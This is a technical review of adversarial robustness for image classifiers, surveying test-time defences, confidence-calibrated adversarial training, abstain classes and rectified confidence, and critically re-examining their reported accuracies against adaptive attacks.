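The theorem has two limits. For a neural network, finding an accepted picture within a given distance is generally intractable, so a practical version has to use something like PGD, which will sometimes fail to find one that exists. The theorem also covers only threat models in which distances add up, as they do for the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. It doesn't cover an attacker who can place one small patch anywhere on a picture, because two small patches in opposite corners don't fit inside one small patch.

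In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) used the reduction to build a defence, noting that researchers had mostly used it to cast doubt on detectors. Their defender sees the unlabelled test inputs before choosing a model, and may also reject inputs. They proved that turning a classifier into a detector in this setting can greatly reduce the number of training examples needed for robustness, and reported higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack and the GMSA attack.

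### What attacks on the whole defence found

HCNN was an early example of what Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) call adaptive test-time defences, which run a new optimization for every input. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, they re-attacked nine later ones, giving the attacker full knowledge of each defence. Like HCNN, seven of the nine alter the input before the network classifies it, and the table shows five of those seven. All figures are for CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, and computation is relative to running the network once.

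| Defence | What the search does | Reported accuracy | After re-attack | Network alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge Defense | Moves away from an even prediction | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversary | Raises confidence in the predicted label | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| AID-purifier | Lowers a second network's probability of an attack | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Contrastive reversal | Lowers a loss that compares altered copies | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
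| SOAP | Makes predictions on altered copies agree | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

The first four methods use adversarially trained networks. Three of them made the network easier to attack, and the fourth made no difference. SOAP uses an ordinarily trained network, and almost all of its apparent robustness disappeared.

Hedge Defense is the method in this group most similar to HCNN. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) starts from the observation that attacked pictures are themselves fragile. On a TRADES network, adding random noise to the attacked pictures cut the success rate of the Square attack from 40.6% to 32.2%. Square's pictures lie close to the decision boundary, so a small change can move them back across it. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, and noise reduced its success rate by less than four percentage points.

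To do better than noise, Hedge Defense starts from a random point near the picture and takes 20 gradient steps that increase the sum of the cross-entropy losses for all C classes. This sum satisfies

$$\sum_{c=1}^{C}-\log f_c(z)=C\cdot\mathrm{KL}\big(u\,\|\,f(z)\big)+C\log C$$

where u gives every class the probability 1/C. Increasing it therefore means moving away from an even prediction. The idea is that adversarial training makes the probability of the correct class change more slowly than those of the wrong classes, so that when the defence attacks all classes at once, the correct one survives.

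Some of their own results support this. They used PGD on the 8,492 test images that the TRADES network classified correctly, and it fooled the network on 2,908 of them. They then ran a second attack on every resulting image to push the network away from its current answer, whether right or wrong. This corrected 1,928 of the 2,908 wrong answers. It left 3,033 of the 5,584 right answers unchanged but made the other 2,551 wrong, so a defender who attacked every answer would break more answers than they corrected. Attacking all classes together is meant to avoid this.

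The theoretical explanation is weaker. Wu, Pan and colleagues analysed a linear model with two classes, in which a step that lowers the sum of the two raw scores moves a misclassified input back across the boundary. The algorithm itself uses cross-entropy losses, whose sum for two classes is −log p − log(1 − p). This sum is smallest at p = ½, so small steps that increase it move a misclassified input farther from the boundary, on the wrong side. The entropy shortcut for HCNN has the same problem. Any gain has to come from the random start, the large steps or having more than two classes.

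In the main tests, Hedge Defense raised the accuracy of the strongest CIFAR-10 network of the time from 66.2% to 72.7% under AutoAttack. An ordinarily trained network only went from 0% to 1.3%, so the effect depends on adversarial training. But the defence searched within 8/255 of an image that an attack could already have moved by 8/255, and the networks had trained at that same radius. The search could therefore end at twice the training radius from the clean image, which the condition for HCNN rules out. The attacks also again targeted the network without the defence. When nine attacks were tried on each image and any one success counted, the gain shrank to 2.5 points.

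Wu, Pan and colleagues also tried an attack designed with knowledge of the defence, essentially BPDA, on a network by Carmon and colleagues. The network had 63.2% accuracy under PGD, and the defence raised this to 66.4%. This attack lowered it only to 65.8%, so they concluded that most of the gain was real. Croce and colleagues attacked the same network with a stronger optimizer and several target labels, and averaged their gradients over the defence's random starts. They measured 59.2% accuracy both with and without the defence.

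Croce and colleagues' results on another network depended heavily on the evaluation. With AutoAttack run on the network alone, the defended version appeared to be 69.2% accurate. However, AutoAttack by default returns the clean picture whenever it fails, so most of the "attacked" pictures in this test were clean. When Croce and colleagues kept the pictures with the highest loss instead, accuracy fell to 65.9%. When they attacked the whole defence, it fell to 61.0%, below the undefended network's 63.0%. A search can lower accuracy because it also moves pictures that the network would have classified correctly.

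The anti-adversary defence of Alfarra and colleagues takes the label that the network predicts and changes the picture in two gradient steps to make the network more confident in that label. Apart from rare numerical accidents, this can't change the answer, so it can't correct mistakes. It seemed to raise robust accuracy to 79.2% because confidence close to 1 almost everywhere gives no useful signal to attacks that rely on gradients or the network's probabilities. Croce and colleagues used an attack called RayS, which uses only the predicted label, and measured 66.6% robust accuracy both with and without the defence. The apparent gain therefore came entirely from gradient masking. HCNN can correct answers because it tries every label, but its output also comes from a search that tends to end at high confidence, so an evaluator should expect the same masking.

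Based on these cases, Croce and colleagues recommend testing any such defence with attacks transferred from the undefended network, attacks that use only probabilities or labels, and gradient attacks on the full defence, with BPDA where gradients fail. Wu and colleagues report results for HCNN only against transferred attacks.

### Defences of 2025 and 2026

Later work has kept the idea of searching at test time but changed the search's objective. In *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) work with ordinarily trained networks, which tend to be wrong with high confidence under attack, so a search for a confident neighbour would start from a confident mistake and stay there. Their method, REAL, first raises the entropy of the prediction to get away from the mistake, then lowers it to try to reach the right label. It combines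 these steps with the search that SOAP uses.

Confidence contributes little to REAL without SOAP. In one test on CIFAR-10, the entropy steps alone lowered clean accuracy from 86.4% to 44.7%, and accuracy under the most successful of seven attacks was 21.0%. SOAP's search alone gave 84.1% on clean images and 51.0% under attack. The full method gave 78.8% and 58.3%, so adding the entropy steps to SOAP gained about seven points under attack and lost about five on clean images.

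There are reasons to doubt the gain. SOAP's 51.0% fell to 3.7% when Croce and colleagues attacked the whole defence. REAL's accuracy is lower under an attack with a single gradient step (58.3%) than under PGD with 20 steps (62.4%). A stronger attack should not do worse, and Croce and colleagues list this pattern among the signs of overestimated robustness. Ma and colleagues tested two adaptive attacks, including BPDA, and report that REAL remained effective, but what happened to SOAP suggests waiting for an independent attack.

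Several recent defences protect CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, without retraining it. *ATAC* (2025) compares how CLIP's internal representation of a picture shifts across altered copies, and corrects the representation when the shifts agree. One of the paper's attacks on the full defence, called Lure, changes the picture so that the shifts agree and trigger the correction, while searching for a version that the system still gets wrong after correction. The paper also attacks an earlier defence, test-time counterattack, in a similar way, and measures how much more accuracy each defence loses than under ordinary PGD.

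Testing such defences against an attacker who knows about them is not yet general practice. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) proposes a rule for when one should intervene, and tests the rule on images that fool an undefended CLIP. It describes this as the standard evaluation in the field and argues that a realistic attacker can download the public model but doesn't know what protects it. Such results hold as long as the defence stays secret. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), which pools predictions from several altered views of an input, is more explicit about this limit. After testing an attacker who knows the defence, it claims robustness only to attacks prepared on a different model.

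Computation after the input arrives may still be useful despite these failures. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) constructed a task on which it provably helps, under standard kinds of cryptographic assumption. Every valid answer must carry a long calculation forward by a certain number of steps, and encryption hides how far the calculation has already gone. An attacker with a copy of a fixed model can feed its answers back to it as new questions until the questions go beyond anything the model could have worked out in training. A defender who can compute after seeing the question carries out the missing steps.

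The task is artificial and generative, so a question can have many valid answers. Gluch and colleagues explain why their argument does not carry over to classification, where each input has one correct label. For classification, they proved that if a task is learnable, then either some fixed model resists every attacker whose computing resources are below roughly the square root of the defender's, or a single attack defeats every defender whose resources are below roughly the square root of the attacker's. Their attacker may submit any input, not only a slightly changed photograph, so the result doesn't settle whether a better search could make an adversarially trained image classifier more robust.

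## Training a classifier to be unsure on attacked inputs

Adversarial training aims for correct answers throughout the neighbourhood of each picture, and low confidence in the remaining errors is only a side effect. Wu and colleagues suggest requiring confident answers only within a radius of about 0.01, which would make low confidence part of the aim. A confidence threshold could then stop attacks that leave this region, and a search for higher confidence could lead back into it.

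They did not train such a network, but two years later Stutz and colleagues developed a method close to their suggestion, called confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT). Stutz's group observed that standard adversarial training requires high confidence in the correct label up to the training radius but sets no requirement beyond it, so attackers often find errors just outside. A network can't sensibly extend a confident answer in every direction from a photograph, because some directions lead towards photographs of other classes, but it can give every class the same probability everywhere between the photographs.

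### How the training works

CCAT trains on batches that are half clean and half attacked. The clean half has the usual cross-entropy loss. For the attacked half, PGD takes 40 steps to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{k\ne y}\,f_k(x+\delta)$$

where $f_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class k. The standard attack lowers the true-class probability and ignores where the rest goes. Suppose it can turn a photograph of a cat into either of two versions. In one, "cat" gets 0.05 and the other nine classes share the rest about equally. In the other, "cat" gets 0.30 and "truck" gets 0.70. The standard attack picks the first version, because its loss is 3.0 instead of 1.2, although a confidence of 0.11 would not pass any useful threshold. The attack in CCAT picks the second.

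The network then learns to match a target that mixes the correct label with an even distribution over all K classes:

$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,e_y+\big(1-\lambda(\delta)\big)\frac{1}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

Here $e_y$ gives probability 1 to the correct label, and ρ sets how quickly the target approaches equal probabilities for all classes as the change to the input grows. Stutz and colleagues used ρ = 10. With a training radius of 0.03 and ten classes, a change of size 0.003 gives λ = 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The target for the correct class is then 0.35 + 0.65/10, or about 0.41, and the target for each of the other classes is 0.065.

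| Size of the change | Target for the correct class, ρ = 10 | Target for the correct class, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.003 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 0.006 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 0.015 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.030 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The region of confident answers is therefore much smaller than the one Wu and colleagues had in mind. Even a change of one pixel step (1/255, or about 0.004) lowers the target for the correct class to 0.32, and at a distance of 0.01 the target is 0.12.

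Stutz and colleagues wanted this steep drop so that the output would be almost flat near the training radius and confidence would not rise again beyond it. On MNIST, they gradually blended an image of a 2 into an image of a 7. The CCAT network's confidence soon fell and stayed low for most of the way, while a network with standard adversarial training remained confident even on blends that did not look like any digit.

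CCAT bases its target confidence on how much the picture has changed rather than on how often the answer is right, so despite its name, it does not aim at calibration in the statistical sense. A photograph of a cat still clearly shows a cat after every pixel value has shifted by 0.015, and a network might classify most such pictures correctly, but CCAT trains it to give "cat" a probability of 0.10.

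### An example with two points

Stutz and colleagues constructed a case in which standard adversarial training must lose accuracy and CCAT does not. All the data lie at two points exactly one training radius apart. Suppose 80% of the pictures are cats, all at the first point, and 20% are dogs, all at the second. Without an attacker, a classifier can label every picture correctly.

In standard adversarial training, the attacker can move every cat to the dogs' point and every dog to the cats' point. The network minimizes its worst-case loss by giving "cat" a probability of 0.8 at both points. It then misclassifies every dog, even when nobody attacks. Making half of each batch clean does not change this.

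With CCAT, the network sees two groups at the dogs' point. The genuine dogs have a weight of 0.2 and the target "dog". The attacked cats have a weight of 0.8, but their target is an even split between the two labels. "Dog" therefore gets 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 and "cat" gets 0.4. At the cats' point, "cat" gets 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. The network now classifies all clean pictures correctly. If $p_0$ is the share of data at the first point, this happens whenever

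$$\lambda(\epsilon)<\min\Big(\frac{p_0}{1-p_0},\,\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\Big)$$

The decay above always meets this condition, because it makes λ(ε) zero.

The example shows only the gain in accuracy, although Stutz and colleagues present it as reconciling accuracy and robustness. No threshold gives both full accuracy and protection, because a cat that an attacker has moved to the dogs' point is identical to a genuine dog. A threshold of 0.5 accepts the cat as a dog, and a threshold of 0.7 rejects it along with every real dog.

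Overlaps of this kind are also unlikely to explain results on real images. Bhagoji and colleagues found that neighbourhoods of the usual size around the training images of two CIFAR-10 classes do not overlap. If CCAT is more accurate on clean images, the more likely reason is that it does not require the network to recognise heavily attacked images.

### Seen and unseen attacks

The main comparison is with half-and-half adversarial training, which uses the same mixture of clean and attacked pictures but keeps the correct label as the target. Stutz and colleagues trained both kinds of network only on ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.03. The table gives the confidence-thresholded robust error at a true positive rate of 99%, again for the most confident result of several attacks. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, the ℓ0 norm is the number of entries changed, and a frame is a border three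 pixels wide that the attacker can change freely.

| Attack | SVHN, half-and-half | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, half-and-half | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, radius 0.03 (seen) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| ℓ2, radius 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| ℓ1, radius 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| ℓ0, radius 10 | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
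| Frame | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

On CIFAR-10, CCAT is somewhat worse against the attacks it trained on and seems much better against most of the others. It rejected every image that an attacker built from random noise, whereas 75% of such images passed the half-and-half network's threshold. Before rejection, its error on clean CIFAR-10 images was 10.1%, compared with 16.6% for half-and-half training and 8.3% for ordinary training.

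CCAT relies on rejecting inputs below a confidence threshold. In a separate CIFAR-10 test with only the confidence-maximizing PGD attack, its robust error was 95.0% without rejection and 63.0% with it, compared with 61.3% and 60.9% for the adversarially trained network. The choice of ρ also matters on CIFAR-10, where the error after rejection was 72.4% at ρ = 1. On SVHN, the error after rejection was 32.8% at ρ = 6 and 42.3% at ρ = 8, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

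The reported ℓ2 errors for CCAT are too low. An ℓ∞ change of at most 0.03 has an ℓ2 size of at most about 1.7, so an attacker with an ℓ2 radius of 2 can use every attack in the first row of the table, and many more. More options can't make a perfect attacker less successful, yet the reported error drops from 68.4% to 52.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 39.1% to 29.0% on SVHN. The ℓ2 attacks must have missed errors that the ℓ∞ attacks found.

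Even if the denominator of this error rate is larger for the ℓ2 attacks, the true ℓ2 error must be at least about 61% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on SVHN. CCAT may still generalize better than half-and-half training, whose ℓ2 error is above 98% on both datasets, but the size of its advantage is unknown because the same attacks may have missed even more errors.

Other results also suggest that attacks on CCAT often fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. On SVHN, the best single attack gave an error of 23.6%, but all the attacks together gave 39.1%. For half-and-half training, one attack found nearly all the errors, giving 52.1% compared with 56.0% for all the attacks together. The confidence-maximizing attack on CCAT reached an error of 5.0% after 200 steps and 22.8% after 1,000 when it started from the clean picture. From a random start, it reached only 5.2% after 2,000 steps. It also needed backtracking,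 which undoes any step that fails to raise confidence and then tries a smaller one.

Stutz and colleagues took this as evidence that CCAT is harder to attack, but gradient masking could equally explain it. When the model assigns nearly equal probability to every class, the gradient gives an attack little direction, so the attack can stall even if the model would misclassify a nearby input with high confidence.

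A test by another group supports this second explanation. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images, with thresholds that kept 95% of correct answers. CCAT had 51.7% accuracy under PGD with 100 steps. An attack that tried each wrong class in turn lowered this to 34.2%, even though it did not take the threshold into account. The same attack lowered the accuracy of TRADES with a confidence threshold only from 57.6% to 53.7%.

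### An extra class for declining

One can also give the network an extra output that means "decline" instead of lowering its confidence. In *Playing it Safe*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) define natural error as the share of clean pictures that the classifier misclassifies or declines to classify, and adversarial error as the share of pictures that an attacker can alter so that the classifier gives a wrong answer instead of declining. They minimize a weighted sum of the two, with a larger weight on adversarial error where wrong answers do more harm.

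They began with a baseline that needs no new training. Take an adversarially trained classifier and decline any picture within a distance γ of a decision boundary. Let F(r) be the share of clean pictures that the original classifier gets wrong or that lie less than r from a boundary. For an attacker with radius ε,

$$\text{natural error}=F(\gamma),\qquad \text{adversarial error}\le F(\epsilon-\gamma)$$

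The second part holds because an attacker has to move the input at least γ past the boundary before the classifier accepts the wrong answer. With ε = 8/255 and γ = 2/255, the adversarial error is at most the original classifier's robust error at 6/255, while the natural error equals its robust error at 2/255. If γ is half of ε, both errors are at most the robust error at ε/2, and the baseline becomes the detector that Tramèr later used in the converse of his theorem.

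The baseline has to attack every incoming picture to estimate its distance from the boundary, and it uses one distance for all pictures. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore proposed Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL), which trains the classifier and its abstain class together. On clean pictures the loss is the usual cross-entropy. On attacked pictures, one version of the loss is

$$-\log\big(p_y(\tilde x)+p_a(\tilde x)\big)$$

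where $p_y$ is the true-class probability and $p_a$ is the probability of the abstain class. If an attacked cat gets 0.05 for "cat", 0.90 for "abstain" and 0.05 for "truck", the loss is only 0.05. Under standard adversarial training it would be 3.0. The attack used in training must find a picture that the network both misclassifies and accepts, so Laidlaw and Feizi adapted PGD and another gradient attack, DeepFool, into six such variants.

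In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, CARL had lower natural and adversarial errors than the baseline and usually abstained on pure noise. They suggest that CARL can learn simpler boundaries because it can abstain between classes, whereas standard adversarial training has to fit a winding boundary between the neighbourhoods of individual images.

In the PGD test by Pang and colleagues, CARL did worse than standard adversarial training with a plain confidence threshold. With thresholds that kept 95% of correct answers, CARL had 51.7% accuracy and the standard adversarially trained network had 57.3%. An abstain class is an output of the network, so an attacker can lower its probability as easily as that of any other class.

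*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022) presents a certified version that doesn't rely on attacks. It counts a picture as safe from a wrong class if, on every permitted version of the picture, either the correct class or the abstain class scores higher than the wrong class. To check this, it uses interval bound propagation, which carries upper and lower limits for all permitted versions through the network layer by layer. The training loss adds together a loss on clean pictures, the usual worst-case loss, and a worst-case loss that accepts either the correct label or abstention, whichever gives the lower loss. The method also uses several abstain classes instead of one.

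*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that, in a simple two-class setting, a better choice of where to abstain can improve robustness only by worsening performance on clean data. CCAT's lower clean error does not contradict this result, because the result is about where a classifier abstains, not how well different training methods learn the task.

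### Predicting the true-class probability

Pang and colleagues proposed that a classifier should reject the images it would get wrong, whether or not anyone has attacked them. The usual approach is to reject attacked images, but an adversarially trained network classifies more than half of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so rejecting them all would discard those correct predictions.

They argued that the true-class probability is the ideal score for this purpose. To see how much it would help, they assumed the labels were known and set thresholds that kept 95% of correct answers. The table gives the accuracy on accepted CIFAR-10 images.

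| Network and input | No rejection | Confidence | True-class probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean | 95.4% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary, 10-step PGD | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100.0% |
| Adversarially trained, clean | 82.7% | 87.4% | 96.6% |
| Adversarially trained, 10-step PGD | 53.6% | 57.2% | 88.8% |

The accuracy figures alone give little indication of how many pictures remain. An ordinary network classifies about 0.2% of the attacked pictures correctly, so its 100% accuracy applies to roughly 20 of the 10,000 test images. For the adversarially trained network, if the threshold rejects exactly 5% of the correct answers under attack, the published figures imply that it also rejects about 18% of the wrong answers when applied to ordinary confidence, and about 86% when applied to the true-class probability.

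Since the true-class probability is unknown in practice, Pang and colleagues trained the network to estimate it. They added a small second output, or head, which reads the same internal features as the classifier and returns a number A(x) between 0 and 1. The rectified confidence is

$$R(x)=A(x)\cdot\max_i f_i(x)$$

The best value for A(x) is the true-class probability divided by the confidence, which is 1 when the prediction is correct. If an attacked image of a cat gets 0.6 for "truck" and 0.3 for "cat", the head should return 0.5, making the rectified confidence 0.3.

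During adversarial training, an additional loss trains R(x) to match the true-class probability on the attacked pictures. Pang and colleagues block this loss from changing the true-class probability, since otherwise the network could lower the loss by making its predictions easier to estimate. The head adds about 1% to training time and model size.

The improvement was small. Under PGD with 100 steps, rectified confidence raised the accuracy on accepted images from 57.3% to 58.2% for standard adversarial training, from 57.6% to 58.5% for TRADES and from 51.7% to 53.9% for CCAT. The ideal score had given a gain of more than 30 points. In another comparison, accuracy was 58.5% with ordinary confidence and 58.4% with rectified confidence. The ordinary confidence apparently came from the same network with the extra head. If so, the benefit came from the additional training rather than from rectifying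 the confidence.

Rejection appears to help far more under AutoAttack, where it raised the accuracy of the network with the extra head from 48.6% to 84.3%. But AutoAttack returns the clean picture when an attack fails, so the correct answers in this test come from unaltered pictures and the wrong ones mostly from altered pictures. Almost any score separates these two groups better than it would separate right and wrong answers if every picture had been altered.

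### What the separability theorem assumes

Two results support the method. One is a lemma about the ideal score, which is the probability the classifier gives to the true class. The lemma applies to answers with a confidence above one half. If such an answer is right, the true-class probability equals the confidence, so it is also above one half. If the answer is wrong, the true class is one of the other classes, which together have a probability below one half. A threshold of one half on the true-class probability therefore separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

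The theorem replaces the true-class probability with the rectified confidence. It uses a number ξ between 0 and 1 for the error of the head, and calls the head accurate at a picture if A(x) is within ξ/2 of its best value. (A second condition, on the ratio of the two, will also do.) Suppose the network's confidence is above 1/(2 − ξ) at two pictures, one of which it gets right and the other wrong. If the head is accurate at both, then

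$$R(x_{\text{right}})>\tfrac12>R(x_{\text{wrong}})$$

With ξ = 0.5, the confidence must be above 0.667 and the head may be off by up to 0.25. If the answer is right, the best value of A is 1, so the head returns at least 0.75 and R is above 0.667 × 0.75 = 0.5. If the answer is wrong and the confidence is 0.7, the correct class has at most 0.3, so the best value of A is at most 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43. The head then returns at most 0.68, and R is at most 0.7 × 0.68 ≈ 0.48.

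Pang and colleagues write that this property prevents an attacker from fooling the label and the rectified confidence together. But this holds only where the head remains accurate, and an attacker would try to make it inaccurate. Suppose the classifier gives an attacked picture of a cat 0.7 for "truck" and 0.2 for "cat". An accurate head would return about 0.29. If the attacker finds a version on which the head returns 0.9, the rectified confidence is 0.63 and the classifier accepts "truck". This doesn't violate the theorem, which doesn't apply to this picture because the head's error of 0.61 is too large for any ξ below 1.

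They argue that the assumption is mild, since a head that always returned 0.5 would never be off by more than 0.5, and any head better than that has some ξ below 1. That holds only if the head still beats a constant guess on the attacked picture. A larger ξ also makes the theorem cover fewer answers. At ξ = 0.9, it covers only answers with confidence above 0.91, which many adversarially trained networks seldom reach. A defender can't tell which answers it covers, because ξ depends on the unknown label.

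A second theorem estimates how hard the head's task is. The range from 0 to 1 is divided into bins of width ξ/2, and the head is accurate enough if it picks the right bin. For ξ = 0.1 there are 20 bins, so the task resembles classification with 20 classes. The same kind of network might reach 90% accuracy on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 and 70% on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, so the head was expected to be accurate on 70% to 90% of test pictures.

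This estimate applies to pictures like those in training. To resist an attacker, the head would have to pick the right bin for every permitted version of a picture, which is another robust classification problem. This moves the difficulty from the classifier to the head, as expected from Tramèr's result that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. Pang and colleagues hoped that the head's task might still be easier, because a large ξ needs only a few bins.

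They tested the theorem experimentally with 10-step PGD, attacking the classifier but not the head. Among the images that met the theorem's conditions, rectified confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Only about half of the attacked images met those conditions, a limitation they acknowledge. Dividing the logits by a smaller temperature let more images meet the confidence requirement, but it also made the head's task closer to a yes-or-no decision.

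### Attacks on the classifier and the head together

Pang and colleagues also tested attackers who know about the head. They ran five attacks, each with 500 steps and ten random starts, that combined an objective for the classifier with one for the head. Some attacks raised the rectified confidence directly, while others maximized the gap between it and the true-class probability. They varied the weight between the two objectives and reported that rectified confidence still did better than the baselines. For one baseline, standard adversarial training with an ordinary threshold, accuracy on accepted images ranged from 52.2% to 56.7% depending on the attack. The lowest value came from an attack that targeted several wrong classes.

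Another test measured the smallest change that both fooled the classifier and produced a rectified confidence above the median for the training set. On CIFAR-10, the average ℓ∞ size of this change was 38.6/255, compared with 15.0/255 when the attack only had to change the label. The attack needed average changes of 30.5/255 against SelectiveNet and 37.5/255 against energy-based detection, two other learned rejectors.

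These averages make the defence look stronger than it would be in use. To succeed, an attacked picture had to be rated more trustworthy than half of the training pictures, but a defender who keeps 95% of correct answers would accept pictures with much lower ratings. The comparison also leaves out ordinary confidence, the most important baseline. The results for the five attacks at a fixed radius are more informative, and in those tests the defence had a modest advantage over a simple threshold.

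### Work of 2025 and 2026

CCAT makes networks unsure near clean pictures, and this has a cost. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* addresses the opposite problem.

A 2025 paper introduces attacks that leave the network's answer correct but make the network unsure of it. In one example, after a change of at most 0.03, the network still classifies a photograph of a Samoyed correctly, but with only 2.3% confidence. The paper proposes adding such pictures to the training set so that small changes no longer cause underconfidence.

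On SVHN, CCAT rejected inputs with confidence below about 0.6, but its training target for the correct class falls to 0.32 after a change of one step in pixel value. A network that matched its targets would therefore reject many barely altered pictures, which would help an attacker who wants to force rejections.

Evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), the method of Sournac and colleagues, trains uncertainty in another way. The network returns a non-negative amount of evidence for each class. Adding 1 to each amount and dividing by the new total gives the probabilities. With ten classes, evidence of 90 for "cat" and none for the rest gives "cat" a probability of 91/100, or 0.91. Evidence of 9 gives it 10/19, or 0.53. With no evidence for any class, each gets 0.10, so the network is unsure by default.

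EV-AT's training loss has three parts. The first reduces to ordinary cross-entropy on the clean image. The second penalizes evidence for wrong classes. The third penalizes differences between the logarithms of the class totals (the evidence plus 1) for the clean and attacked images, and PGD searches for the change to the image that makes this difference largest. EV-AT is meant to keep both the answer and its uncertainty the same under attack, whereas CCAT has an explicit target of low confidence on attacked images.

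Sournac and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They averaged the results over clean images and images attacked with AutoAttack, and measured selective performance with the AUGRC, for which lower is better.

| Version of EV-AT | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.5% | 6.7% |
| Plain cross-entropy as the clean loss | 69.6% | 7.9% |
| No perturbation of the weights during training | 68.5% | 8.2% |
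| No penalty for differences under attack | 20.1% | 37.7% |
| Standard cross-entropy attack during training | 71.3% | 6.4% |

The evidence-based loss helps, but perturbing the weights, a technique from earlier work, helps at least as much. The special attack on the evidence is unnecessary, since the standard attack gave a slightly better AUGRC.

The AUCs of 0.93 to 0.98 calculated earlier from this benchmark may be too high, because AutoAttack is not designed to get past the entropy threshold and may have left clean pictures in the test. Pang and colleagues attacked every picture with 100-step PGD and measured an AUC of only 0.77 for the confidence of a network with standard adversarial training.

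Some recent work no longer relies on a single confidence score. *Learning to Verify* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks, lists current approaches that include two-head models, training with a reject option, and checks on whether different models agree. It concludes from this work that a detector should combine several kinds of model behaviour and must also recognise attacks it was not trained on.

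## Attacks aimed at the confidence signal

A classifier that rejects low-confidence inputs gives attackers two new goals. They can look for an input that the classifier gets wrong with enough confidence to pass the threshold, or they can lower its confidence in a right answer until it rejects the input. Standard attacks are not designed for either goal, so they are a poor test of such a classifier.

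### Why standard attacks miss confident errors

Standard PGD lowers the true-class probability, and what happens to the other classes depends on the gradient. If $p_j$ is the probability of class j and $z_j$ is its logit, then

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_j}=p_j-\mathbb{1}\{j=y\},\qquad \frac{\partial \log p_k}{\partial z_j}=\mathbb{1}\{j=k\}-p_j$$

The left formula describes the standard attack on an image with label y, and the right formula describes an attack that raises the probability of a chosen wrong class k.

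Suppose that partway through an attack on a photograph of a cat, the network assigns probabilities of 0.02 to "cat", 0.50 to "dog" and 0.48 to "truck". The standard attack pushes the "cat" logit down and the other two up, with nearly equal weights of 0.50 and 0.48. The two wrong classes therefore tend to rise together, and the confidence stays near 0.5. An attack that targets "dog" has weights of 0.50 for "dog" and −0.48 for "truck", so it pushes the "dog" logit up and the "truck" logit down. A classifier that rejects inputs with confidence below 0.9 would reject the result of the first attack and might well accept the result of the second.

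Detectors have often failed against attackers who take them into account. Carlini and Wagner got past ten published detectors this way in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen more defences, even though the designers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks. One of the paper's main lessons is that an attack needs a simple objective that is high only when the attack has succeeded. Against a confidence threshold, an attacker can use the probability of a wrong class as that objective.

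### Searching for a confident mistake

Stutz and colleagues attacked their confidence-calibrated networks (CCAT) by maximizing the highest wrong-class probability. They used backtracking, which undoes any step that fails to raise this probability.

The attack starts with a step size of 0.001, combines each new gradient with the previous direction, and divides the step size by 1.1 after each failed step. On SVHN, it produced an error of 5.0% after 200 steps with backtracking and 2.6% after 300 steps without it. The two settings take about the same amount of computation.

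Different runs also found errors on different images. On SVHN, all 84 runs together reached 39.1%, while the best one reached 23.6% and the next four only 12.5% to 13.7%. Further runs would probably have found more.

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, confirmed this with a different search. Their attack runs once for each wrong class j and maximizes

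$$\log p_j(\hat x)\quad\text{over all } \hat x \text{ within the radius}$$

The attack then keeps the result with the highest wrong-class probability. Each run takes 200 steps, and Chen and colleagues repeated the attack from several starting points and with three step sizes.

They trained new CCAT networks with the original settings and compared the two attacks. The table gives the robust error with detection, which counts rejected clean images as failures. The thresholds rejected about 1% of correctly classified clean images on MNIST and about 5% on the other datasets.

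| Dataset and radius | Attack with backtracking | Separate attack on each class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 (seen) | 11.5% | 16.8% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 14.7% | 24.5% |
| SVHN, 8/255 (seen) | 35.9% | 54.7% |
| SVHN, 16/255 | 37.7% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (seen) | 56.3% | 72.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 61.8% | 91.2% |

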